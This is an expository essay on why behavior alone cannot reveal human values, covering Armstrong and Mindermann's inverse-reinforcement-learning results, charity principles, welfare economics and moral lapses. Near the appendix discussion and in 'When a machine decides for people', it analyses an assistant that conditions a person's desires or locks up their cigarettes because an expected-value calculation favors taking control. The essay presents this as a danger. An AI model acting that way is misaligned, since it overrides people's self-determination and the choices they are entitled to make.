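Their Proposition 8 concerns the sensible decomposition itself. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that reverses the sign of the rewards and then does what p would do. If (p, R) is compatible with π, so is (−p, −R), because the two reversals cancel. The flipped pair takes only a couple more minus signs to describe. For the weak-willed salad lover, the flipped rewards are 0 for a donut and −1 for a salad. His flipped planner reverses those values, adds 1.5 for sweetness and takes the donut. Under this explanation, he pursues what he dislikes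 and gets the donut he prefers only because the pull of sweets outweighs that habit. An assistant that accepted it would keep salads away from him.

### What the proofs depend on

The length of a program depends on its language. One could design a language that writes the sensible decomposition as a single symbol and makes all the others extremely long. Switching languages changes every length by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore prove their propositions for *c-reasonable* languages, those in which the conversions take at most c bits. Nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable in general, but one that needed a long program to reverse a sign or find the largest number in a list would be a strange choice.

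Even a small c can make a simplicity prior strongly favor one version, but that preference reflects the conventions of the language. If the two minus signs take ten bits, the prior favors the version without them by about a thousand to one. A language that described people as minimizing a loss function could put the minus signs in the other version. An analyst who relied on the thousand-to-one preference would be inferring the man's taste in food from a choice of notation.

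In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), a referee raised a related concern about the submitted version. The number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length, so if the constant is large, many programs are within that distance of the shortest one, and being among them means little. The referee wanted an upper limit on the constant.

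The proofs also apply only to this measure of simplicity. Stuart Armstrong posted an informal version of the argument on the AI Alignment Forum, where Rohin Shah wrote that he found the proof suggestive, but that it doesn't clearly extend to every form of *regularization*, the machine learning practice of penalizing complicated models.

### Is the sensible explanation more complex?

Proposition 7 shows that the degenerate pairs are near the minimum length, but the sensible pair could be there too. Armstrong and Mindermann need a further claim to conclude that favoring simplicity would lead the analyst away from the sensible pair. Their Conjecture 9 is that any decomposition people would find reasonable is well above the minimum length. They don't prove this, and they point out that a formal definition of "reasonable" would probably solve the whole problem.

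They first argue that human irrationality is highly detailed. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A full decomposition has to do more than name this *anchoring bias*. It has to specify how strong the bias is for each person and product, and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs contain no such detail. Under the indifferent and greedy pairs nobody ever makes a mistake, and under the anti-greedy pair everyone loses one point at every step.

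However, the policy contains the same detail, since it specifies what each person would pay for chocolate and for wine. So the sensible pair must need information that the policy lacks. As evidence, Armstrong and Mindermann cite disagreements about what is rational. Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same conduct. In experiments on the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles that conflicts with standard decision theory, participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of questions can change how people assess their own values. If the judgment depends on who makes it and when, specifying one judgment takes extra bits. Finally, philosophers and economists have long searched for a simple way to infer values from behavior without finding one.

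The sensible decomposition could still be the shortest way to generate the behavior. That is plausible for a chess program. A table of its moves in every position would be astronomically long, but "look five moves ahead and try to win" nearly describes the program in one sentence. The indifferent pair would contain the same description, plus an instruction to play that way without having winning as a goal. So simplicity would slightly favor the sensible decomposition.

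If people are like the chess program, the arguments for Conjecture 9 are much weaker. Human bias can be arbitrarily complicated without making the sensible pair longer than its rivals, because the rivals have to reproduce the same behavior. The long search for a good decomposition shows that it is hard to find, as the laws of physics were, but doesn't show that it is long. Disagreement about rationality is better evidence for the conjecture, but it may only show that some of the people judging rationality are mistaken.

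The best reply is that people probably aren't much like the chess program. Its programmer wrote the goal and the search procedure as separate parts, but nothing in evolution required our values to be separate from our ways of pursuing them. The shortest program for a person's behavior might describe a network of neurons with no component that corresponds to a reward function. Someone would have to decide which parts of the network an assistant should respect and which it should correct. Even if the sensible pair of planner and reward function were the shortest, the pair with both signs flipped would be only a few bits longer.

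Conjecture 9 therefore remains open, and it would be hard to test, since no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. The submitted version of the paper instead had a formal theorem, which assumed that a full account of a person's mistakes adds more than 5C bits to the description of their policy, where C is the constant mentioned above. The same referee objected that nothing justified this assumption and that the 5 seemed chosen to make the proof work. The referee later accepted the authors' explanation and raised the paper's score, but the final version makes only the informal conjecture.

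### The comparison with physics

If simplicity can't separate values from planning, it might also fail to separate the laws of physics from the initial state of the universe. A physicist could claim that there are no laws and that everything just happens in the order it does. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* considers the theory that invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation could count against the angels, but this makes no practical difference, because an engineer who believed in them would build the same satellites.

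It does matter with values, because an assistant acts on the reward function and not only on the prediction. A comment on the same post describes someone who drinks coffee every morning and has never tried heroin. One analyst concludes that the coffee is a mistake and the person would prefer to drink less. Another reasons that the person would be happy on heroin and keep taking it, so the mistake is not having tried it. Both explanations can predict the same behavior, but an assistant that acted on the second would endanger the person by encouraging them to take heroin.

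The comparison isn't entirely fair to physics, since physicists also want to know what would have happened in other circumstances, and "everything just happens" doesn't answer that. But physicists can often create those circumstances, for example by dropping a heavier ball. Nobody knows how to run the corresponding experiment on a person, which would be to replace their values, leave their planner unchanged and watch what they do.

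### Penalizing slow or lopsided explanations

The greedy pair seems to use more computation than it needs. To find the action with the highest reward, its planner has to check each available action by running the whole policy to see whether π would choose it. With 1,000 actions, the planner runs the policy 1,000 times, although one run would be enough. A complexity measure that includes running time might therefore exclude the greedy pair.

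Armstrong and Mindermann consider two such measures, one that adds the running time to the program's length and one that adds only its logarithm. With the logarithm, 1,000 runs instead of one add only about ten bits. Adding the full time penalizes repeated runs much more heavily, but they avoid this penalty by letting the planner read the program that computes the rewards. If that program only checks whether an action matches π, the planner can run π once and copy the answer. This works only if planners may inspect code. The indifferent pair doesn't require this, because its planner never uses the rewards and so takes about as long as the policy itself.

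Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function doesn't help either. The indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward function, and the greedy pair has a very simple planner. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but not mixtures of them. For example, the analyst could treat the man as an automaton on some days of the week and a greedy maximizer on the others.

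A more promising idea is to attribute a goal to someone only if the goal is much simpler than the behavior it explains. Winning is a simple goal that explains very complicated moves, while the greedy pair's reward function is as complicated as the policy. But this approach rules out the donut hater only by assuming that the person pursues the goal competently. It also gives little guidance about the weak-willed salad lover, whose competence is in doubt.

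### Looking inside the head

The theorem concerns policies, but the physical process by which a person's brain produces behavior is also evidence. If the man's brain represented the salad as better and a separate circuit for sweetness then overrode that signal, we would have good reason to think him weak-willed. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that the mechanism can provide information that the policy does not, provided that the analyst knows what its parts mean. The hard part is establishing that a given circuit represents what is better and not merely what the man has learned to praise.

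Armstrong gives an example in which knowing a machine's complete program isn't enough to determine what it wants. The machine presses button 0 until someone else presses button X, and then it presses button 1. Each further press of X makes it switch again. Three interpretations fit this program. The machine might want to press button 0, with X working like forced brain surgery. It might want to press button 1, with X freeing it from a constraint. Or it might always be rational, with X changing what it enjoys.

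A commenter on the original version of the post, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, objected that such a machine, like a retractable pen, has no values. That seems right about the machine, but Armstrong replied that many values people haven't examined closely behave in much the same way, since arbitrary influences can change them.

The interpretation matters most when the assistant can press X itself. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider an assistant that could condition a person to pursue something else. Suppose the man's meals are worth a total of 6 to him if the assistant leaves him alone. If the assistant conditions him to crave tap water, his meals will be worth 5.9 by his original values. But the assistant assigns a 5% probability to the view that conditioning changes what is good for him, in which case unlimited water would make the total 10. The expected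 value of conditioning him is then 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 5.9 ≈ 6.1, which is more than 6, so the assistant conditions him. Even if the assistant is certain of his original values, it may gain by taking control whenever he pursues them badly.

### Is the theorem trivial?

The one-line proof may make readers suspect that the theorem has no practical importance. Any theory with a completely unrestricted part will fit anything, and Everitt and colleagues call their own version unsurprising. The NeurIPS referee who asked about the constant also thought the regret result added little to Everitt and colleagues' result, and advised emphasizing simplicity more. Another referee complained that the paper made strong claims about people without any data from them. Data could not affect the first theorem, which is a matter of logic, but would bear on Conjecture 9 and on how often the problem causes trouble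 in practice.

A commenter on Armstrong's forum post argued that the need for assumptions is not a great obstacle, because there are plenty of natural ones. The commenter gave the example of picking up a kitchen knife that morning and making a sandwich instead of stabbing themselves in the gut. Assuming this choice was sensible is enough to reject the anti-rational explanation. Armstrong replied that any particular reward function is easy to reject, but very many others remain, and that nobody had yet stated the natural assumptions in enough detail to make IRL work.

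How much detail the assumptions need depends on Conjecture 9. If the sensible pair is a thousand bits longer than the degenerate ones, the assumptions have to supply about a thousand bits to make up the difference. If it is among the shortest, the sandwich and a few similar examples may provide much of the detail needed.

Another commenter, on the original post, suggested assuming that people learn from experience. A small child choosing between a cupcake and a cricket might at first eat the cricket and cry, but by the fiftieth time reliably take the cupcake and smile. We would naturally infer that the child prefers cupcakes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove guarantees for such inferences, given assumptions about how the person learns. But a child who was getting better at obtaining what they disliked would behave the same way, so we are also assuming that learning leads people toward what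 they value.

### Deciding what counts as a mistake

Armstrong and Mindermann describe their theorem as an instance of a problem that David Hume raised in the eighteenth century. Hume observed that statements about what *is* the case do not imply what *ought* to be without some further premise. In their version, behavior is the "is", the reward function is the "ought", and the further premise is an assumption about the planner.

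The comparison with Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" is useful but imperfect. That someone values salad more than donuts looks like a fact about their psychology, which one can accept without thinking that anyone ought to eat salad. In this respect the theorem is closer to the familiar point that different theories can fit the same data. Hume's gap appears when the analyst labels some of the man's choices as mistakes. Those labels aren't in the record of what he did, and they mean that he should have chosen differently by his own standards.

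Paul Christiano makes a related argument about what he calls the *easy goal inference problem*. The problem is to find any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a table of what that person would do after any possible sequence of observations. It is "easy" only because it leaves out the practical difficulty of gathering data and running large calculations. Christiano considers the problem wide open, and thinks it would remain hard even if the person were making simple decisions in a toy universe.

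His argument depends on the difference between copying people and improving on them. If an assistant only has to match a human expert, a more accurate model of the expert is always better. But a perfectly accurate model also reproduces the expert's errors. To do better than the expert, the assistant needs a model of mistakes, which Christiano calls "the main affair," to identify which parts of the behavior to discard. The standard way of training a model, rewarding accurate predictions, can't teach it this, because a donut lover and a weak-willed salad lover behave the same way, so both explanations get the same score.

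Christiano doubts that describing how people fall short of rationality will be easier than describing human behavior in full. Progress in cognitive science might help, but he thinks it is more likely to show that the question wasn't well defined. If we ask what the human brain is optimizing, the most principled answer is probably something like reproductive success, which isn't the set of values we want to infer. Armstrong and Mindermann see a similar problem with treating biases as an efficient use of limited mental resources in the environments where humans evolved. That could provide a prior over planners, but only if we assume that human goals roughly amount to reproductive success.

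Unlike the theorem, Christiano's argument doesn't require dividing a person into a planner and a reward function, since he would accept any reasonable representation of what the person wants. It can therefore also persuade readers who find that division artificial. But it proves less, because a problem nobody has solved may still be solvable. Christiano grants that in narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, people are close enough to rational that a simple model of their errors works. He doesn't expect this to extend to designing a city or running a company.

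People nevertheless judge one another's values and mistakes every day, and they often agree. The theorem applies to them as much as to any program, so they can't be relying on behavior alone. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, not learned from observation, about what is worth wanting and what counts as roughly rational. They call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a few would be enough for a program to learn the rest from data.

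## Assumptions that make the inference possible

If people share assumptions about one another's values and lapses, a program might be able to use the same assumptions. Stuart Armstrong takes this view in his post *Figuring out what Alice wants*, describing the inference of values as "impossible in theory, but doable in practice." People agree much more often than they would by chance about whether someone is angry, and they agree that being drunk impairs judgment. A program that learned the assumptions behind such judgments could apply them to anyone, whereas learning one person's values wouldn't reveal another's.

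One commenter objected that behavior identifies people's assumptions no better than it identifies their values. Armstrong agreed that extracting the assumptions is no easier than extracting the values, but he thinks it can be done. Other researchers have tried to write down suitable assumptions directly.

### People who are nearly rational, or whose goals are known

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn a person's planner from data with as few assumptions as possible. In their example, a graduate student starts a paper a month early, expects to need two weeks, and still misses the deadline. An analyst who attributed this to hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night, and an assistant acting on that conclusion might delete the draft so that the student could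 write it again.

Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This isn't enough, because someone who consistently pursued the opposite of what they valued would satisfy it too. So Shah and colleagues also assume either that the person is close to optimal or that the analyst knows what the person wants in some of the tasks.

Both versions use a *value iteration network*, a neural network that takes a map and its rewards and returns a probability for each action. Its layers approximate repeated applications of the Q-value formula, but with adjustable weights, so the network can learn to reproduce whatever planning errors appear in the data.

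When some rewards are known, the program adjusts the weights until the network behaves like the person on those tasks. It then freezes the weights and adjusts the unknown rewards on the other tasks until the network's behavior again matches the person's recorded behavior. When no rewards are known, the program first trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal planner and uses it to make an initial guess at the rewards. It then adjusts the weights and rewards together. The program relies on the assumption that the person is nearly rational only for this starting point, but without it the inferred rewards were practically worthless.

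The tests used simulated travelers on 196-square grids with rewards on seven squares. One kind of traveler planned optimally. The others were naive hyperbolic discounters, sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, shortsighted planners, and planners who overestimated or underestimated the probability of the most likely outcome. Shah and colleagues tested each kind with and without softmax noise. They scored each method by planning optimally with the inferred rewards and measuring the share of the available true reward that this earned. The table averages their results over the six kinds of traveler.

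| Planner used to infer the rewards | Travelers without noise | Travelers with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to plan optimally | 87% | 47% |
| Network trained to make softmax choices | 75% | 85% |
| Network trained on tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network trained to plan optimally, then adjusted to the travelers | 87% | 86% |
| Exact calculation, assuming optimal planning | 96% | 48% |

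Learning the planner was better on average than assuming the wrong one, but Shah and colleagues conclude that this gain was much smaller than the loss from using a network, which plans only approximately. For an optimal traveler, exact calculation yielded 98% of the available reward, while the learned planners yielded 86% to 89%.

The table supports that conclusion only for travelers who made no random errors. When travelers did make them, exact calculation did far worse than the learned planners, presumably because it treated the errors as deliberate. The grids were also a mild test of systematic bias. Exact calculation earned 96% with naive discounters who made no random errors, even though it ignored their discounting. Shah and colleagues suggest that a traveler who eventually reaches the best square reveals where it is, which is enough to score well. A smoker who almost never abstains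 does not reveal a preference for abstaining in this way.

The approximate planner is no longer such an obstacle, because *Supervised Reward Inference* leaves it out and trains a network to infer rewards directly from behavior. On the same grids, this method earned nearly all the available reward with every kind of traveler. In a simulated robotics test, an arm reached toward the place where an object should go, without picking anything up. A robot trained on the rewards inferred from these gestures moved the object 82% of the way to its goal on average, compared with 90% for a robot trained on the true rewards.

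The method relies on known rewards instead of assuming that people are rational. It can learn even from a robot arm that always heads for the mirror image of its goal, as long as the arms in the training data did the same. But it needs many known rewards. The main robotics tests used 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labeled states each. When the demonstrating arm circled the wrong spot, cutting this to 80 tasks with 100 labeled states each reduced the score for moving objects from 0.78 to 0.02.

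It is hard to see where the labels would come from for human values. Suppose an experimenter pays the man in the cafeteria to pick colored tokens, and he reliably picks the ones worth most. If he chooses food the same way, he can't be a donut hater who takes whatever he likes least, or an automaton who ignores rewards. But he could still be a donut lover or a salad lover with a weakness for sweets, because tokens wouldn't trigger that weakness. A test of it would have to include donuts, and the analyst would need to know in advance how much the man values them.

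### Reading people charitably

Philosophers of language have faced a similar problem. Suppose a speaker of an unknown language utters the same sentence whenever it rains. The sentence might mean that it is raining, or it might mean that it is dry, with the speaker wrong every time. Donald Davidson argued in the 1970s that an interpreter has to assume that the speaker's beliefs are mostly true and consistent by the interpreter's own standards, because otherwise the interpreter could not tell what those beliefs are about. This assumption is called the *principle of charity*.

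David Lewis asked how the complete physical facts about a man he called Karl could settle what Karl believes and desires. One of his principles is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons, by our standards, for what he does. Another is that Karl should believe what his evidence supports and want what someone with his history could sensibly want, also by our standards.

Lewis's principle about sensible desires rules out the greedy explanation, on which a person wants exactly what they do. His principle about good reasons would not, since such a person always has a reason to act. Lewis later gave the example of someone whose basic desire is for a long life, unless they were born on a Monday, in which case they want to live for an even number of weeks. Such a desire could fit a person's conduct perfectly, but a charitable interpreter would not attribute it to anyone.

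Charity can also separate belief from desire. The walker who went to the noodle shop 80% of the time revealed only that the probability of its being open, multiplied by the value of the noodles, was 5.4. If the walker has just read a reliable notice that the shop opens nine days out of ten, we can charitably assume that the walker believes it, which makes the probability 0.9 and the value 6. The economists' assumption of rational expectations is a strict form of the same idea.

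However, charity doesn't settle how to interpret a lapse. The smoker may value smoking and act sensibly but be insincere about wanting to quit, or he may sincerely want to quit and act foolishly out of weakness of will. Charity favors the interpretation that makes him most sensible overall, but it doesn't specify how much foolish conduct should count against insincere speech. Interpreters may then rely on their own values, and someone who disapproves of cigarettes will find it more charitable to suppose that he wants to quit.

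Interpreting people charitably can also mean overestimating how rational they are. Baker and others proposed in 2009 (as recounted by Banerjee and colleagues) that people understand one another through *inverse planning*, Bayesian inference from a model of rational action. If so, people will tend to miss irrationality in others, as Liu and colleagues also suspect.

The philosopher Richard Grandy proposed a *principle of humanity* instead, which tells interpreters to expect the mistakes they would make themselves in the other person's place. An interpreter who follows it can account for temptation, but can't expect mistakes that nobody has noticed. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that psychologists discovered many cognitive biases only recently, which suggests that our intuitive grasp of bias is poor.

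A charitable interpreter may also see consistent preferences where none exist. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) questions whether reward functions can represent human preferences, because people may hold values that they can't measure against each other and may construct preferences only when a choice comes up. For example, someone who has never compared their career with their friendships has no relative weighting of the two for an interpreter to infer.

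### Deciding which choices count

Inconsistent choices are also a problem for welfare economists, who have to say which policies make people better off. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose using choices without first explaining them. They say a person *unambiguously chooses* x over y if the person never chooses y when x is available. The resulting ranking has no cycles under weak assumptions, and it draws more distinctions than any other criterion that never overrules a choice. Bernheim argues in *Behavioral Welfare Economics* that the approach avoids assumptions about people's underlying objectives that may be impossible to verify.

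A hyperbolic discounter prefers $110 on day 31 to $100 on day 30 when both dates are far off, but switches as they approach. This person doesn't unambiguously choose either option over the other, so the criterion doesn't rank them. It does rank $110 on day 31 above $90 on day 31, because nobody in this example ever chooses the smaller of two sums paid on the same day.

This caution becomes a serious limitation when choices are noisy. A softmax chooser picks each available option some of the time, so with enough data the criterion can't rank any option above another. The criterion could be loosened to rank x above y when the person chooses x much more often, but then a smoker who smokes on 19 of 20 occasions would count as better off smoking.

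The main refinement Bernheim and Rangel allow is to exclude choices made under suspect conditions. A standard example is an American tourist in London who looks left and steps in front of a bus coming from the right. The tourist didn't see the bus, so stepping out isn't evidence of a wish to be hit. Evidence about attention can establish this without a detailed theory of what the tourist wants.

Temptation is harder to classify. The $110 is better if the analyst excludes choices made when money is available immediately, but the $100 is better if the analyst instead excludes choices made a month ahead, because the person can't yet feel what waiting is like. The analyst also has to decide whether a donut down the hall is the same option as a donut at the counter. If it is, the man in the cafeteria chooses inconsistently, but if the walk makes it a different option, his choices are consistent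 and there is nothing to exclude.

In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden criticize preference purification, which means treating departures from standard theory as mistakes and reconstructing the preferences people would have acted on if they had reasoned correctly. They argue that this implicitly splits a person into an inner rational agent and an outer psychological shell that traps it. The criticism does not apply to Bernheim and Rangel's basic criterion, because that criterion never overrules a choice. It does apply once an analyst excludes some choices to find out what the person really wants.

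The objection has some force in the cafeteria example. A man who takes a donut when he sees one and a salad when he doesn't may have made no error of fact or logic. Even if he reasoned perfectly, he might still want donuts at the counter and salad elsewhere, so asking what he would choose under perfect reasoning doesn't reveal a single underlying preference.

*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* presents an impossibility result and attributes the differences between approaches to how they infer welfare-relevant preferences from behavior. Some assume these preferences don't depend on context, and others treat the consumer as sovereign. An analyst can't fully accept both assumptions about the man in the cafeteria, because his choices depend on context.

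*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by distinguishing *procedural* rationality, which concerns how people reason, from *structural* rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. Purified preferences can then serve as a standard for judging a person's attitudes, without assuming a hidden agent who already meets it. This answers the charge of bad psychology but doesn't settle which coherent set of preferences the analyst should choose, since always waiting for the $110 and always taking the $100 are both coherent.

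The law sometimes settles such questions by rule. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) discusses software that acts for people under a legal duty of loyalty and care. Under the *prudent investor rule*, which many American states have adopted, a trustee serves the beneficiaries by following modern portfolio theory. The trustee can therefore aim for the best return for a given risk without inferring anything from how the beneficiaries handle their own money. But the rule ignores differences between people. If a beneficiary wants to avoid certain businesses for political reasons, the trustee doesn't necessarily have a duty to sell investments in them.

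### Looking inside a poker player

Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker example to illustrate how the process behind a choice can reveal its purpose. A player, also called Alice, holds two kings. Together with the cards on the table, they give her a hand that her opponent Bob can beat only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is one of the 990 pairs he could have. But Bob has been playing very confidently, which suggests that he has them. Alice can call his bet or fold, and she calls.

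If Alice wants money, she called because she trusts the odds and expects to win. But she may want Bob's affection and hope to flatter him by letting him win a large sum. In that case, she called because she trusts her reading of his confidence and expects to lose. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand.

Armstrong and Mindermann write a short program for each version of Alice. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates the same chance from Bob's behavior and calls if it is below one half. Both programs call in this hand, but a reader can see from the code that Alice wants money in the first version and Bob's affection in the second.

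An observer could also learn Alice's motive by watching what she does after glimpsing Bob's cards, or by listening to what she tells her friends. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong accepts this but argues that it works only because the observer already assumes that Alice is a normal human. An agent could want Bob yet act like a money-lover in every situation. We dismiss this possibility because no human we know is like that.

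Reading the program also requires an assumption about what its variables track, because their names may be misleading. Brains have no variable names at all. Suppose the variable labeled as Alice's chance of winning in the second program actually tracks Bob's. The program then calls when Bob will probably lose, so Alice wants money after all. A preference for simplicity couldn't rule out this same reversal of sign.

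Armstrong proposes to work out what internal variables mean by testing which facts about the world they predict. That should work for a variable representing the chance of winning, because an analyst can compare it with how the hands turn out. It is less clear what to compare with a variable that is supposed to mean "better." Alice's actions and statements are the obvious candidates, but the meaning of that evidence was already in doubt.

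Even if the analyst can recognize such a variable, it may represent someone else's preference. Armstrong provisionally defines a basic preference as a mental model of a situation with a label that marks some outcomes as better than others. A commenter on *Figuring out what Alice wants* pointed out that when we think about someone else, our model of that person includes its own labels. If Alice's mental model labels a night at the opera "better", she may love opera, or she may be thinking about Bob, who does. The commenter was still more optimistic about this approach than about any other way of learning values, but expected most neuroscientists to doubt that they could carry it out within ten years.

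### Asking people what they regret

What people say about their own choices is a simpler source of evidence. The smoker says he regrets each cigarette. If the analyst assumes such reports are sincere and accurate, she can use them to identify which of his choices were lapses.

Armstrong uses reports as part of a larger plan for inferring values. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), a podcast episode about the plan, presents it as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which people supply the right assumptions and leave most of the inference to the machine. The main assumption is that a person's preferences consist of comparisons they make in their own mental models, such as "I wish I were rich." Armstrong calls these *partial preferences* because each compares situations that differ in one respect and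 leaves everything else aside. He describes this definition as a normative assumption that does not follow from any fact about the world.

The machine could find partial preferences by asking short hypothetical questions. Long conversations are riskier because they can give the person new preferences. The machine gives each preference a weight that reflects its strength, then adjusts the weights using the person's *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about what to prefer. Finally, it adds the weighted preferences together into one utility function.

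Suppose the smoker's craving has a weight of 5 and his concern for his health a weight of 3. On these weights alone, smoking wins by 5 to 3. But he also wishes he didn't crave cigarettes. If this wish halves the weight of the craving, abstaining wins by 3 to 2.5. If it reduces the weight by only a quarter, smoking wins by 3.75 to 3. The analyst therefore needs to know how much a wish about one's own desires should count, and asking the smoker only produces another preference to weigh. Armstrong later tried the procedure on a simple agent in *Full toy model for preference learning*, which made him suspect there was a cleaner way to combine partial preferences.

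How much an analyst can learn from people's reports of their preferences depends on the analyst's assumptions about when those reports are wrong. Suppose the man in the cafeteria says he wishes he ate more salad, and the analyst initially thinks he is equally likely to be a donut lover or a weak-willed salad lover. A salad lover would say this 90% of the time. If a donut lover would say it only 10% of the time, the analyst should now be 90% sure that the man prefers salad. If donut lovers like to sound disciplined and say it 60% of the time, the analyst should be only 60% sure. The analyst can't determine from the man's behavior which figure is right.

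People can also be sincerely mistaken. Benthall and Shekman note that stated preferences change with framing, especially when the same decision can look like a chance of gain or a risk of loss. The college tennis players' stated targets may not have been the ones they acted on. Regret can mislead too, because people often regret sensible choices that turn out badly. Someone who turns down a sure $45 for a 50% chance of $100 may regret it half the time, but that doesn't make the gamble a mistake.

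One could try to remove these errors by asking what a person would say after long reflection with full information. The commenter who debated Armstrong offered this as a rough definition of values that sometimes works. Armstrong worries that people might drift during very long reflection to views that have little to do with their original values. The analyst would again need a standard for good reflection to distinguish such drift from improvement.

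### When a machine decides for people

The more mistakes an analyst attributes to a person, the more reason an assistant has to make decisions for that person. Armstrong and Mindermann examine this danger in an appendix, where they say that a machine *overrides* a person's reward function when it puts the person in a situation where their own behavior leads to high regret by that function. For example, a manipulative advertisement leads shoppers to buy things that are bad by their own standards, while an informative one can help them get what they value. Both kinds increase sales, so a program that learned from purchases alone might conclude that shoppers value the product in both cases.

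A machine built to serve someone's interests can still have reason to override him. The smoker who values smoking at 0.2 and abstaining at 0.8 has a regret of 0.57 per occasion, so he gains 0.57 if a machine locks up his cigarettes. If the machine has his values backward, he loses 0.57 instead. If it is 60% sure he would rather abstain, his expected gain from the lockup is 0.6 × 0.57 − 0.4 × 0.57, or about 0.11. The same calculation favors taking control at any confidence above one half.

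The calculation gives no weight to letting him decide for himself. A machine that is 90% sure would leave the cigarettes alone only if his freedom to choose were worth at least 0.46 per occasion, more than half the value of abstaining. His behavior doesn't reveal how much he values that freedom, so someone has to supply the figure.

Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their definition of overriding a person doesn't capture mental integrity or self-determination. It compares the person's behavior with the best possible behavior, so even a machine that leaves an irrational person alone counts as overriding them. Smitha Milli and colleagues had argued that a robot that best serves people's preferences shouldn't blindly obey an irrational person. Armstrong and Mindermann describe "the darker side of that argument," which is that such a robot would take control away from the person.

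Lawyers disagree about a similar question, whether a loyal agent must follow the client's directions (the *obedience* model) or may use its own judgment for the client's benefit (the *best-interests* model). Benthall and Shekman prefer the best-interests model for software, because people can't give complete instructions to systems they don't fully understand. But a system can allow for mistakes without taking over. In one of their examples, an email provider may keep deleted messages for a short time in case the user deleted them by accident. The equivalent for the smoker might be a cupboard that opens ten minutes after he asks, which would only slightly inconvenience him if he really wanted the cigarette.

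## Reading moral values off flawed conduct

A smoker's lapse mostly harms the smoker, but people who lie or take more than their share harm someone else, and often break a principle they would state themselves. To learn moral values from such conduct, an analyst has to work out which acts express what a person thinks is right and which are failures to live up to it.

### An embarrassing question

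Dana often says that honesty matters more than comfort. She promised to check a friend's grant application but never opened it. When he asks what she thought, she says she read it and it looked fine. Admitting the truth would have embarrassed her, which she counts as a loss of 2. At least four explanations fit both the lie and her praise of honesty.

| Explanation | What she values besides her comfort | Why she lies |
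|---|---|---|
| Weak-willed | Honesty, worth 3 | Embarrassment feels twice as bad when it is seconds away, so it counts as 4 |
| Indifferent to honesty | Nothing relevant | Lying spares her the embarrassment |
| Mistaken about the harm | Her friend's interests | The lie will cost him 5, but she thinks it will cost him 1 |
| Keen to seem honest | Being thought honest, worth 6 | She sees a 10% chance of getting caught, an expected loss of 0.6 |

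If Dana is indifferent to being honest herself, she may praise honesty because she wants other people to be honest with her. If she wants to seem honest, the praise helps her reputation. Hare would have rejected the explanation that she lied out of weakness of will and taken the lie as a sign that her praise is insincere.

The analyst can learn more by changing the circumstances. Suppose the friend also sends out an anonymous form asking who has read the application, and answering yes brings a small reward of 0.5.

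| Situation | Weak-willed | Indifferent | Mistaken | Keen to seem honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face to face, as before | Lies | Lies | Lies | Lies |
| Anonymous form | Tells the truth | Lies | Tells the truth | Lies |
| Face to face, knowing the real harm | Lies | Lies | Tells the truth | Lies |
| Face to face, with a 50% chance of getting caught | Lies | Lies | Lies | Tells the truth |

These tests separate the four explanations only if Dana's values stay the same across situations. She might think people owe each other tact in person and accuracy on forms. Her lie would then not be a lapse, and taking away the embarrassment would change what she thinks is right as well as what tempts her. An analyst who takes her answer on the form as her real standard is assuming that embarrassment only distorts her choices. Telling her about the harm may also fail as a test if she settled on the low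 figure because it excused the lie.

Guilt would be evidence against indifference. *Human neurocomputational mechanisms of guilt-driven and shame-driven altruistic behavior*, a brain-imaging study, found that guilt depended more on how much harm people had done, while shame depended more on how responsible they were. Guilt also did more than shame to make them compensate the victim. If Dana secretly stays up late correcting the application, guilt is a better explanation than worry about her reputation. The analyst still has to assume that she feels guilty because she violated her own values, but the guilt may instead come from a strict upbringing whose rules she no longer accepts.

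An unprompted confession is the strongest evidence of honesty when discovery was unlikely. If discovery was likely, someone who only wants to seem honest also has a reason to confess before the truth comes out. Even when discovery is unlikely, confessing may be an easy way to earn a reputation for candor, so an analyst who reads it as a sign of honesty has to assume something about which rewards the person expected.

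Dana could also bind herself in advance, for example by asking her friend to quiz her on the next draft. If she is weak-willed, she values the truth at 3 and, ahead of time, counts the embarrassment as only 2, so she would give up as much as 1 to make the lie impossible. If she is keen to seem honest, she might give up the same amount to get credit for honesty, unless no one would know. Treating the commitment as evidence of her real values means assuming that her preferences when she plans reflect those values better than her preferences when she has to answer.

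### Flipping a coin and ignoring it

*In a Very Different Voice* (Batson, 1997) reports laboratory experiments that created a similar conflict. Each participant assigned herself either a task with a chance of a reward or a dull task, and the other task went to a second participant. When nobody mentioned morality, 16 of 20 women took the better task, though only one of the 20 later called this moral. In another version, participants could flip a coin in private. About half did, and 9 of those 10 took the better task. A fair coin gives nine or more wins in ten flips about 1% of the time.

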